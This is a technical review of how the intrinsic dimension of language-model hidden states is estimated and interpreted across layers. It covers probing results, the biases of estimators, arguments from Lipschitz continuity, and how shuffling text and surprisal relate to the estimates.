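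This study measured the dimension of both the hidden state at each layer and the feed-forward term that the layer adds to it. The dimension of the feed-forward terms rose to a clear peak in the middle of the model and then fell. The dimension of the hidden states changed more smoothly, often without a sharp peak. Cheng and colleagues found their peak in the hidden states, so the peak in the feed-forward terms is related evidence, not a direct replication. A hidden state is a sum of many such terms, so its dimension need not follow that of the latest one.

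### Comparing the neighbours of each text

Two layers can have the same ID and still arrange texts differently. Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance to find out whether the arrangement changes at the peak. It tests whether texts that are close together in one set of hidden states are also close in another.

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are two layers and that the cloud has $N$ texts. For each text $i$, find its nearest neighbour $j(i)$ in layer $A$. Then rank all the other texts by their distance from $i$ in layer $B$, and note the rank of $j(i)$, written $r^B_{i,j(i)}$. The information imbalance is the average rank, rescaled:

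$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_{i,\,j(i)}.$$

If every text has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, all the ranks are 1 and the result is close to 0. If the two layers are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the result is about 1. Cheng and colleagues treat values up to 0.1 as low. With 10,000 texts, that allows the nearest neighbour in $A$ to have an average rank of up to 500 in $B$, which is fairly loose agreement.

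The measure can differ between the two directions. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a parabola, $y = x^2$. Here $x$ predicts $y$ better than $y$ predicts $x$, because points with similar values of $x$ always have similar values of $y$, but points with similar values of $y$ can have opposite values of $x$.

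Cheng and colleagues first compared each layer with the first layer of the same model. The imbalance towards the first layer peaked in largely the same layers as the ID, though the pattern was less clear in OLMo. Texts that were nearest neighbours at the ID peak were thus often far apart at the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation and capture something more abstract. But at the first layer, the last token's hidden state has taken in little of its context and mostly reflects the token itself, so the result may only mean that texts at the peak no longer group by their last token. This is necessary for abstraction but doesn't demonstrate it.

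They also counted how many consecutive layers after a given layer could be predicted from it with an imbalance of 0.1 or less. This number dipped at the peak, so the arrangement of texts in the peak layers soon changes. The imbalance towards the last layer had no clear relation to the first peak. It fell quickly in the last few layers, as the hidden states came to resemble those the model uses to make its prediction.

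When two models were compared, low imbalance values clustered where the peak layers of one were paired with those of the other, even though the models had different developers and, in some cases, different training data. A text's nearest neighbour in one model's peak layers therefore tended to be a close neighbour in the other's. Low values also occurred outside the peaks, so a high ID may be sufficient for this similarity but is not necessary.

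Pythia and OPT, which had the highest ID estimates, predicted the arrangement in the other models better than those models predicted theirs. This asymmetry may result from the difference in dimension alone, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Pythia and OPT represent more about each text. Acevedo and colleagues computed the imbalance between a random vector with 100 components and a shorter vector that kept only some of them, and found that the full vector predicted the partial one better than vice versa.

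Cheng and colleagues also compared layers using three measures other than information imbalance. Only linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) gave results they could interpret, and these broadly agreed with the information imbalance. One of the two that failed was the overlap between sets of nearest neighbours, which Valeriani and colleagues had used successfully on proteins and images.

### What classifiers can read from the peak layers

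To test for abstract content more directly, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a given property of a text from its hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each task at each layer. Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units.

Two of the tasks tested for surface features of a sentence. One was to classify the sentence's length into one of five ranges, and the other was to identify which of 1,000 words it contained. The probe's accuracy on sentence length began to drop sharply at or shortly before the start of the ID peak. Its accuracy on word content fell after the first few layers and tended to recover after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to predict a specific word.

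The other three tasks required more than surface information. The probe had to detect whether two adjacent words had changed places, whether two clauses were in the wrong order, or whether a random noun or verb had replaced the original, as in "she poured the milk into a Thursday". On these tasks, accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak and stayed about the same in later layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the probes were not just memorizing the examples.

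OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models. Probe accuracy on sentence length also falls later in OPT, and accuracy on the harder tasks rises later. This suggests that the peak and the probe results are linked. If they only happened to occur at similar depths, one would expect OPT's accuracy to level off at the same layer as the other models'.

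Cheng and colleagues left out five other tasks from the same collection, which limits the conclusion. The probes did almost perfectly at every layer on three of them. The other two concerned the grammatical structure of the sentence, and their results were hard to interpret, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to labels produced by automatic parsers. The evidence about syntax therefore comes from the task of detecting swapped words.

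Cheng and colleagues also used linear classifiers on the hidden states to predict whether film reviews were positive and whether online comments were toxic. In every model, accuracy levelled off within the peak and remained high afterwards. They had located the peak using novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, so its position predicted where useful information would appear in quite different texts. All of this evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the dimension of a layer to see whether the model's abilities changed. They leave that test to future work.

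### Do better models have higher or earlier peaks?

If a model analyses its input at the peak, an earlier peak leaves more layers to refine the prediction. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea by comparing the peak with average surprisal, which is lower in models that predict text better. The maximum ID had a rank correlation of −0.46 with surprisal ($p = 0.09$), a weak sign that better models have higher peaks. The layer where the peak began had a correlation of 0.65 with surprisal ($p = 0.01$), so better models tended to have earlier peaks.

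These correlations come from only 15 data points, one for each combination of five models and three corpora. The points are not independent, since a model's peak begins at almost the same layer on every corpus. The effective sample for the second correlation is therefore closer to five, and the $p$-value of 0.01 overstates the evidence. A single unusual model could produce most of the effect. For example, if OPT had the three highest surprisals and the peak began at the same layer in all four other models, the correlation would be 0.69.

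*Geometry of Decision Making* tested a different link, which Ansuini and colleagues had found between accuracy and a low ID at the last layer. It estimated the ID of the last layer's feed-forward term. Across six Llama models, the rank correlation between accuracy and ID was negative on all nine data sets for which the paper reports one, ranging from −0.14 on social science questions to −0.94 on SST2, a set of film-review sentences. With only six models, a rank correlation has to be at least about 0.89 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only the SST2 result met that threshold.

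The link was also inconsistent across all the models that did better than guessing. The correlation was −0.80 on one set of film reviews but 0.05 on the social science questions. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, three models with accuracies between 80% and 85% had last-layer estimates of about 15, 19 and 28. The paper concludes that last-layer ID is a very weak indicator of accuracy. One reason may be that an image classifier has to reduce each picture to one of a fixed set of labels, while a language model's last layer must distinguish between all the tokens that could come next.

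The same paper examined at which layer a model's answer becomes readable. It took the hidden state after each layer and applied the model's final matrix, which normally turns only the last hidden state into scores for the next token. This shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at that layer. On science and mathematics exam questions, accuracy always rose most sharply after the ID peak. On COPA, the sharpest rise coincided with the drop in ID that followed the peak.

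This is consistent with the finding that probes already succeed at the peak. A probe learns to extract information from a particular layer, but the final matrix can only use information in the form that the last layer uses. It is plausible that the peak layers contain what the model needs to answer, and that later layers turn it into a choice between A and B. But the order of events was different in Pythia models that solved arithmetic problems. In the larger ones, accuracy began to rise just after the ID estimate reached a low point.

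### Peak or valley

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models first process meaning at the peak. Valeriani and colleagues had placed the richest representation of meaning in the valley after it, based on how many of each point's nearest neighbours shared its label.

For proteins, the labels were superfamilies, groups of proteins with similar structures and a common ancestor. The comparison excluded close relatives, so that similar sequences alone could not produce a match. The share of matching neighbours was near zero at the input, grew steadily through the peak, reached about 0.8 in the valley and fell to 0.4 at the last layer. For images, the labels were the objects in the pictures. The share was highest at about 40% of the model's depth, where the ID estimate had its minimum. It reached 0.15 in the smallest model and 0.35 in the largest.

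Their evidence for language was preliminary. In Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, on sentences from film reviews, the layer profile had three peaks and two valleys. Neighbours most often shared the same sentiment at the first valley, about 30% of the way through the model. That depth falls within the peak in four of the five models that Cheng and colleagues studied, so the two groups may partly be describing similar depths in models with different profiles.

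Some of the disagreement also comes from where the two papers place the end of the peak. Valeriani and colleagues say that meaning is better expressed "at the end of the first peak". Cheng and colleagues extend the peak to the steepest part of the fall, and they found that probe accuracy levelled off somewhere within it and did not drop in the valley. Their results show that the relevant information is available by the end of the peak, but not that the peak layers represent it better than the valley does.

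Cheng and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the other group averaged over tokens and used nearest neighbours as a classifier. The classifier is probably the more important reason. Nearest neighbours share a label only if the label has a large effect on distance, whereas a trained probe can pick out the relevant direction and ignore the rest.

A simple model shows how dimension affects the two methods. Suppose points vary randomly with variance 1 along each of $d$ axes, and the two labels shift them by 1 in opposite directions along one axis. The average squared distance is $2d$ between points with the same label and $2d+4$ between points with different labels. In 5 dimensions these averages are 10 and 14, so neighbours will often share a label. In 40 dimensions they are 80 and 84, so the label makes little difference to which points are close. But a classifier that uses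 only the relevant axis is right 84% of the time in both cases.

If both places contained the same information, a test based on neighbours would favour the valley, while a trained probe would find no difference. This fits both sets of results, because Cheng and colleagues tested whether a layer contains information about meaning, while Valeriani and colleagues tested whether that information dominates the distances between points.

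Averaging seems less able to explain the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues tested its effect in an image-classification network and found that averaging over positions in the image lowered the ID, most of all in the early layers, but left the overall shape of the curve across layers intact. That network was not a transformer, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

Acevedo and colleagues compared three ways of representing a sentence in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used the sentence's last token, the average of its tokens, or all of its tokens joined into one long vector. They gave the model sentences from novels in English and in Italian translation, and used information imbalance to test whether English sentences that were close together had translations that were also close together. They left out the last two tokens of every sentence,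 which were usually punctuation and would have made the sentences look alike for trivial reasons.

Averaging gave the best match between the languages, which suggests that the meaning of a sentence is spread over many tokens. But all three methods gave their best match in the central layers. If the dispute came from the choice between averaging and the last token, we would expect that choice to change which layers matched best, but here it mainly changed how well they matched. Acevedo and colleagues connect these layers with the peak found by Cheng and colleagues. But Cheng and colleagues found that peak in much smaller models, and "central" could include both a peak and the valley after it.

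There are also theoretical arguments for both high-dimensional and low-dimensional representations. Cheng and colleagues cite neuroscience work in which high-dimensional representations make it easier to learn a new category from a few examples. They also cite work, mainly on vision, in which low-dimensional representations resist noise better and are easier to separate with a flat boundary.

The best layer to take hidden states from depends on how they will be used. Valeriani and colleagues propose choosing the layer at the ID minimum, which requires no labels. When they searched for related proteins by nearest neighbour, a layer from the valley around this minimum was about 6% more accurate than the last layer. For a trained classifier, the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost any layer from the later part of the peak onwards would work.

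## Whether the estimates measure a true dimension

The dispute about peaks and valleys rests on the assumption that a layer with a higher estimate has a higher true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer reject this, arguing that the usual estimators greatly underestimate the dimension when it is high, and that the rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in dimension because no layer can increase it. How serious their objection is depends on whether an estimate is meant to approximate the limit that defines dimension or only to describe a point cloud at the distances that separate its points.

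### Estimates of high dimensions are too low

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points evenly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension, and ran TwoNN and Levina and Bickel's estimator on them. Both estimators underestimated the true dimension, and the error grew drastically as the dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove it. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more coordinates made little difference, so the bias depends on the true dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

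Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, trace the shortfall to neighbourhoods that take up a sizable fraction of the cloud. There are no points beyond the edge of the cloud, so a ball that crosses the edge must grow further before it includes the next neighbour. This makes the ratio of the two distances too large, which lowers the estimate.

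TwoNN also underestimates the dimension of data from a simulated molecule. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics*, described each shape of the molecule by the 45 distances between its ten heavy atoms. Ten atoms have 30 coordinates, but the distances don't depend on the molecule's position and orientation, which account for 6 of them, so the true dimension is 24. TwoNN estimated 7.6 from 100 shapes and 15.6 from 200,000, and the estimate was still rising.

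Capelli also worked out why the rise is so slow. For data from a smooth $d$-dimensional distribution, the leading error shrinks as $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of points. Halving this error takes 4,096 times as many points in 24 dimensions and about a million times as many in 40. Fitting the formula to the measured values and extrapolating to infinite $N$ gave 24.8, 23.5 or 25.3, depending on the number of correction terms. This is a good result for a molecule, but the formula requires a smooth distribution, and nobody has shown that hidden states have one.

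Researchers usually respond to the bias by calling an estimate a lower bound. If the bias were similar at every layer, the shape of the layer profile would still be meaningful. The second argument is against this defence.

### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

The function can stretch distances by at most a factor of $L$. Multiplication by a matrix, the usual activation functions, normalization and the addition of a layer's output to its input all have such a limit, and so does any chain of them.

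Self-attention is an exception. Its weights depend on dot products between vectors, which can grow without limit, so no single $L$ works for every input. Schulte and Rügamer note that a finite $L$ exists on any bounded set of inputs, and they restrict the result to such a set. That seems reasonable for the models in question. For example, the five that Cheng and colleagues studied normalize their vectors before each attention step, which keeps the inputs bounded.

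The proof compares two balls. Take the ball of radius $r/L$ around a point $x$. After the layer, all of its points lie within $r$ of $f(x)$. With $\mu$ for the distribution before the layer and $\nu$ for the one after it, this means

$$\nu\big(B(f(x),r)\big) \ge \mu\big(B(x,r/L)\big).$$

If the probability inside a ball of radius $r$ falls as $r^d$ before the layer, then after the layer it is at least a constant times $(r/L)^d$. The stretching factor $L$ changes only the constant, so the probability still cannot fall faster than $r^d$ as $r$ shrinks, and the dimension after the layer is at most $d$.

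Stretching, bending or folding a wire does not turn it into a sheet. Some continuous curves do fill a square, but they are not Lipschitz, because they stretch short distances by arbitrarily large factors.

Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through Llama-3.1, Mistral and Pythia, the estimates rose in all three models, mostly in the early layers. Each estimate was an average of GRIDE at six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64. In image networks the estimates rose even within a single category of picture, so the rise does not come from mixing categories that have different dimensions. If the true dimension cannot rise but the estimate does, the bias must differ between layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not track even relative changes in the true dimension.

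### Countably many texts have dimension zero

For language, a shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length can be numbered, and a model assigns one hidden state to each position in each prompt. Every hidden state that can occur therefore has some probability $c$ greater than zero. A ball of radius $r$ around that state has probability at least $c$, however small $r$ is. Since $\log c / \log r$ goes to 0 as $r$ shrinks, the dimension is 0 at every layer.

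Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images. Words are discrete to begin with. A stored image also has finitely many possible values, but they regard that as a side effect of recording light, which varies continuously.

The proof is correct, but it makes the Lipschitz argument redundant for language models. If the dimension is 0 at every layer, it cannot rise or fall, and an estimate of 15 is wrong at every layer for the same reason. The proof also shows that the limit concerns distances far smaller than those in any real sample. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Almost no two texts in a sample of 10,000 will be near-copies of each other, so the distances between them contain no information about the gaps between all possible texts. Researchers who report an ID of 15 can hardly be trying to estimate a limit already known to be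 0.

### What makes the estimate rise

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for the cause of the pattern. The distances between neighbouring hidden states grow from layer to layer, and in the early layers the distance to the nearest neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the 64th. Suppose a point's first two neighbours are 10 and 11 units away, and both distances increase by 20. The ratio of the second distance to the first drops from 1.10 to 1.03, and if every point had these ratios, the TwoNN estimate would rise from 10.5 to 30.5. In later layers the farther neighbours move away slightly faster than the near ones, which lowers the estimate again.

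The number of coordinates cannot explain a change between layers, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. Nor are hidden states from different texts simply becoming closer to perpendicular, because their average cosine similarity stays at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.

The length of the hidden states, by contrast, grows with depth and closely follows the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer think this growth very likely drives the distances. Growth alone cannot explain the estimates, since multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves all the ratios between distances unchanged. Convolutional image networks also pose a difficulty for this explanation, because their vectors tend to get shorter with depth while the ID estimate still rises. The estimates must depend on how the growth is shared among directions.

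To examine that, Schulte and Rügamer computed the entropy of the eigenvalues at each layer, which is the linear measure described earlier without the final exponential. The entropy curve closely resembled the ID curve in all three language models, and they found a similarly strong connection in image networks. Higher entropy means the variance is spread over more straight directions, and no theorem prevents it from rising. They propose reading the layer profile as a record of how variance spreads out and then concentrates again.

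The resemblance was observed in the curves, not derived. ID and linear dimension can differ enormously, as the closed curve with 4,096 coordinates showed. Ansuini and colleagues found no rise and fall in image networks when they measured dimension with PCA. The entropy gives more weight to small eigenvalues than a count of components does, which may explain the difference. The choice of cloud matters too. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, report what looks like the opposite pattern, a mid-layer "compression valley" in models that predict the next token. But their entropy measures use the tokens of one prompt or the average vectors of many prompts, while Schulte and Rügamer used last tokens.

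Capelli's analysis of noise suggests how distances could grow by similar amounts. Add independent variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of $D$ coordinates. If $D$ is large, this adds nearly the same amount, $2D\sigma^2$, to every squared distance. As long as the added variation is small enough to leave the order of the neighbours unchanged, an estimate of $d$ rises to about

$$d\left(1+\frac{2D\sigma^2}{r^2}\right),$$

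where $r$ is the typical distance between neighbours before the addition. In a language model the added variation need not be noise. Attention brings context into the last token's hidden state, and contexts differ from text to text in many ways. This can be only part of the explanation, though, because Cheng and colleagues found that neighbours at the peak are often far apart at the first layer, so the order of the neighbours does change.

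### A strip that widens

TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1.1 for 100 points scattered evenly over a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. A point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away, five times the width of the strip, so its neighbours lie almost on a line with it. Stretching the width a thousandfold turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2.

The true dimension was 2 throughout, but the estimate nearly doubled. The theorem still holds, because the stretching is Lipschitz with $L = 1000$. Neither estimate is a mistake, because at a resolution of 0.005 the narrow strip varies in one direction and the square in two. Using 100,000 points could also give an estimate near 2 for the narrow strip without stretching it, because the spacing between points would be about a tenth of the strip's width.

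The theorem allows an estimate to rise across a layer if the estimate is read as describing the point cloud at a finite scale. In the proof's inequality, a ball of radius $r$ after the layer corresponds to a ball of radius $r/L$ before it, and the difference between the two radii disappears only as $r$ approaches zero.

Facco and colleagues proposed this reading before the criticism, when they introduced TwoNN, and Cheng and colleagues state that ID depends on scale in almost every real system. The reading also affects a test that Schulte and Rügamer propose for future estimators, which requires that estimates never increase across Lipschitz layers. TwoNN fails this test on the strip, although it describes the strip correctly at the scale of neighbouring points. The test is suitable for an estimator of the limit, but a good estimator of dimension at a given scale would fail it.

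A second gap would remain even if text were continuous, because the theorem requires each layer's cloud to be a function of the previous layer's cloud. This holds for convolutional networks when each point represents a whole picture, but not for last-token clouds, because attention also draws on the other positions. Suppose each text has two tokens whose hidden states contain one independent number each, $a$ and $b$. Before attention the last token's hidden state is $(b, 0)$, and afterwards it can be $(b, a)$. The last-token cloud then goes from one dimension to two, although the pair of tokens had two dimensions all along. Image transformers are an even clearer case, because Schulte and Rügamer used a special summary token that starts out as the same vector for every picture. Its cloud is at first a single point, so the cloud's dimension would have to rise for the token to represent anything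 about the picture.

The high-dimension bias does not explain the rise and fall either. Huang and colleagues corrected for it by comparing each cloud with simulated samples of the same size and known dimension, and the estimates still rose and fell in four convolutional networks. The height of the peak was much less certain, as two versions of the correction, which treat the angles between neighbours differently, gave values 100 to 214 dimensions apart.

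### Which claims survive

Cheng and colleagues' finding of a mid-layer peak that depends on training and word order still holds if the estimates describe the representations only at a finite scale. They chose the neighbourhood scale by looking for plateaus, so two of their estimates may describe different scales. This is unlikely to explain the peak, because Schulte and Rügamer applied the same six scales at every layer and still found a rise followed by a slight fall. Comparisons of the peak's height between models or corpora need more caution. The probing results rely on labels and the comparisons of neighbours rely on the ranks of distances, so neither is affected.

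The estimates do not support claims that hidden states lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Cheng and colleagues write that language models compress their input to a manifold whose dimension is orders of magnitude below the ambient one. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* goes further and models all the hidden states of a layer as part of a smooth manifold that takes up 1–3% of the ambient dimensions. Those percentages come from about 1,800 points per layer. Even with 200,000 points, the estimate for Capelli's molecule was less than two thirds of its true dimension, and the shortfall gets worse as the dimension increases. A small sample would therefore be expected to give a low estimate whether the cloud of points had moderate or very high dimension.

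The bias also makes the size of a difference unreliable. It compresses high values, so a rise from 20 to 30 does not mean that the data vary in 50% more directions. The typical values of 40 for last-token clouds and 10 for single-text clouds are not directly comparable either, because the clouds differ in size and spacing.

The claim that a layer creates new dimensions is also unsupported. A layer may amplify small differences that were already in the cloud, as with the strip, or bring in differences from other tokens. Either would raise the estimate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the directions, for example by checking whether a direction that matters at the peak already had a small amount of variance several layers earlier.

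### A direct test on token vectors

The estimators assume, without testing it, that the data are locally smooth. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, devised a test for the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. They count the other tokens within each radius of a given token and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. On a manifold that is not too strongly curved, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension, so a significant change of slope is evidence against such a manifold.

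They also tested a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which allows extra directions in which the data vary only a little, as they would across the width of a thin strip. In a fiber bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows, because the small directions stop adding to it, but it cannot rise.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia. This is about one token in a thousand, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the smallest p-values, which account for the number of tests, range from about $5\times10^{-9}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$. The test also rejected the fiber bundle hypothesis at a few tokens in every model except Pythia. Some of these tokens have several meanings or grammatical roles. For example, "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb.

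The slopes are at least as relevant to ID estimates as the rejections are. In GPT-2, the median slope was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones. The corresponding medians were 48 and 6 in Mistral, and 4,096 and 11 in Llemma. A single dimension estimate for any of these vocabularies would therefore depend mostly on the choice of radius.

Robinson and colleagues note that a manifold with very strong curvature could also produce the rejections, and that a rejection does not identify the structure that is there instead. Their results also concern only token vectors, not the hidden states of later layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* accepts these results but proposes that the later layers organize the hidden states into a manifold, and it cites its own ID estimates as confirmation. Those estimates cannot confirm this, because TwoNN returns a number for almost any set of points, whether or not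 they lie on a manifold. Running the slope test on hidden states would be more informative, and Robinson and colleagues say it works on any point cloud.

### Rotating the coordinates

The axes of a hidden state are partly arbitrary. If we rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, the model gives the same outputs, so any number meant to describe the model should also stay the same. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, checked this for parallel analysis, a method of counting linear dimensions. Parallel analysis shuffles each coordinate's values separately across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. It keeps the leading principal components of the real data for as long as each has more variance than its counterpart in the shuffled data.

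A rotation leaves the eigenvalues of the real data unchanged but changes those of the shuffled data, because the shuffling works on one coordinate at a time. In a control experiment that isolated this effect, the number of components changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. In the full procedure, the change was typically only 2 components out of about 39. But when Karasan used the components to judge whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer, a rotation reversed a median of 26% of the judgements.

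Rotating the representations preserves every distance between points, so distance-based estimators of intrinsic dimension such as TwoNN, GRIDE and the minimum spanning tree should give the same result before and after, apart from rounding. The participation ratio and the entropy of the eigenvalues don't change either, provided that the coordinates aren't rescaled first.

Karasan did not test nonlinear ID, however, and the study covers only rotations. Other rewrites of a model preserve its outputs but not the distances between its activations. In a feed-forward layer with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000. This leaves the outputs unchanged but makes the cloud of activations inside that layer a thousand times wider along one axis. As with the strip, the ID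 estimate can change even though the model's behaviour has not. The hidden states between layers are less exposed to this problem, because stretching one axis would change their lengths, which the normalization step depends on.

### What a careful study should report

These problems suggest several checks for any study that estimates the ID of hidden states.

1. Show the estimate as a curve over a wide range of scales, so that readers can judge whether it has a plateau. Halving or doubling the scale is too weak a test. On Capelli's fitted curve, going from 200,000 to 400,000 points would add only about half a dimension to an estimate that is still more than eight too low.

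2. Explain how the scale was chosen. Most local estimators set it implicitly by fixing the number of neighbours, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes, and picking a plateau by eye leaves room for wishful choices. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2024), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, automate the choice by requiring the density to be constant at all distances below the selected scale.

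3. Use the same number of points and the same neighbours for all the clouds in a comparison, and state both. Capelli warns that TwoNN values from samples of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

4. Run the estimator on artificial clouds of the same size. Some should have a known dimension, to show how large the bias is. Another should be a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the layer. If it gives the same ID estimate as the hidden states, the eigenvalues are enough to explain the result, as Schulte and Rügamer suspect. A much lower estimate for the hidden states would be evidence of structure that linear measures miss.

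5. Plot a linear measure next to the ID estimate. Schulte and Rügamer recommend the entropy. For the participation ratio, the correction by Chun and colleagues removes most of the dependence on sample size.

6. Repeat the analysis after scaling all hidden states to the same length. Huang and colleagues generated 70-dimensional data in which some points were much farther from the centre than others, and a standard estimator that combines distances and angles returned 22.8. When they divided out the differences in length, it returned 71.9. Standardizing each coordinate separately is a different operation and needs its own justification, because it makes the estimate depend on the choice of axes.

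## How the estimate depends on the text that is fed in

Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a text lowers the ID estimate in last-token clouds. In single-text clouds, shuffling has the opposite effect: Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raised the mid-layer peak for texts of 1,024 tokens. Word choice, sentence structure and genre also affect the estimate, and the number of distinct words in a sample can reverse a comparison.

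### Shuffling between texts and within them

Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled texts to different degrees by cutting each one into equal blocks and putting the blocks in random order, from four blocks of 256 tokens to 1,024 blocks of one token. For a scientific paper in Llama, smaller blocks gave a higher peak in intrinsic dimension. Averaged over 2,244 texts, the peak was higher for fully shuffled texts than for the originals with all three estimators used. Shuffling doesn't change how often each word occurs, so the rise cannot come from a richer vocabulary.

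Another experiment kept the word order of Wikipedia passages but replaced between 10% and 100% of the words with random ones. The average ID was already visibly higher at 10% and rose with the share of replaced words, mostly levelling off between 40% and 60%. This is weaker evidence that a loss of meaning raises the ID, because random replacements also add new words.

Viswanathan and colleagues also took a 20-token stretch from the middle of each of their 2,244 texts and built last-token clouds from the ordered and shuffled versions. This time, in the same Llama model, the ordered stretches had the more prominent peak, as Cheng and colleagues had found, so a difference between models does not explain why the two shuffling results conflict.

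The estimate probably falls for shuffled text because fewer features vary from one text to the next. Each point in a last-token cloud represents the end of a different text. Two points differ partly because the final tokens differ, and partly because of what the model has computed from the preceding words, such as who did what or whether a clause is still open. In ordered text, many of these computed features vary independently, and each can add a direction in which the points vary. Shuffled words may still indicate the topic, but they don't form a sentence for the model to analyse.

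In a single-text cloud, the distances are between positions in the same text, which share a topic, and phrases recur. In a court ruling, "the defendant" appears many times in similar surroundings, so its hidden states are close together and differ in few ways. Shuffling puts different words before each occurrence, so the hidden states differ in more ways and the estimate rises.

On this account, word order increases the differences between texts and reduces the differences within each text. Neither group tested this directly. Viswanathan and colleagues explain the single-text result in a similar way, citing evidence from Acevedo and colleagues that shared meaning lowers the ID. For last-token clouds, however, they suggest the opposite relationship, that shuffled texts have a lower ID because they share less meaning. It is more consistent to explain the lower ID by the loss of features that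 depend on word order.

### Predictable texts have lower estimates

Shuffled text is also harder to predict, which suggests a more general link between ID and surprisal. Viswanathan and colleagues compared the average surprisal of each of the 2,244 texts with the logarithm of its ID at each layer. The two were positively correlated from the early layers onwards in all four models they tested (Llama, Mistral, Pythia and OPT).

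In OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with GRIDE at neighbours 4 and 8. Viswanathan and colleagues contrast this with earlier results from Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, who found correlations of 0.13 with TwoNN and 0.51 with ESS for last-token clouds in the same model. The earlier correlations compare whole corpora, with one ID for each, so they don't measure the relationship across individual texts.

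A text with a high ID at one layer tends to have a high ID at the others. The correlation between the ID of an inner layer and that of the last layer was above 0.6. The correlation between an early layer's ID and the uncertainty of the model's prediction therefore doesn't show that this uncertainty is already determined at that layer.

### From scores to entropy

Viswanathan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the link. It uses the entropy of the next-token prediction,

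$$S = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. The entropy is the surprisal one would expect on average if the next token were a random draw from the model's own probabilities. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Their argument has three steps. First, the token scores (logits) are a linear function of the last hidden state, so the cloud of logits should have a similar ID to the cloud of hidden states. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithms of the two IDs was 0.98. Second, a cloud of logits with a higher ID should produce probabilities with higher entropy, and the correlation was 0.6. Third, the average entropy over a long text should be close to the average surprisal, as it was in Llama.

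The second step is the difficult one, and they support it with a toy case. Suppose that only $D$ tokens can come next, and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

$$\langle S\rangle = \sum_{k=2}^{D}\frac{1}{k} \approx \log D - 0.42.$$

This gives an expected entropy of 1.93 for 10 tokens, 2.60 for 20 and 3.28 for 40, so each doubling adds about 0.7. The $D$ probabilities must sum to one, so they have $D-1$ degrees of freedom. For large $D$, the expected entropy therefore grows as the logarithm of this dimension.

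The toy case doesn't prove the second step for a language model, because it assumes a link between the dimension and the number of possible tokens. Real logits could lie along a one-dimensional curve on which thousands of tokens are always about equally likely. The entropy would then be high and the ID would be 1. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no general proof.

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) gives counterexamples to any fixed relationship between ID and the entropy of the next-token prediction. One is to multiply all the hidden states by a constant, which leaves the ID unchanged but multiplies the logits by the same constant. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy is 0.83. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to about 0.0005, and dividing them by 10 raises it to 1.10, almost the maximum. In the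 models discussed here, normalization before the final matrix largely prevents such rescaling, so ID and entropy could still be correlated in practice.

Pedashenko and colleagues also dispute the correlation itself. Across texts of different lengths, they found that ID correlated with the cross-entropy loss, but only weakly once they divided the loss by text length. Length cannot explain the result of Viswanathan and colleagues, who used exactly 1,024 tokens of every text. The two groups used different models, estimators and collections of text, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

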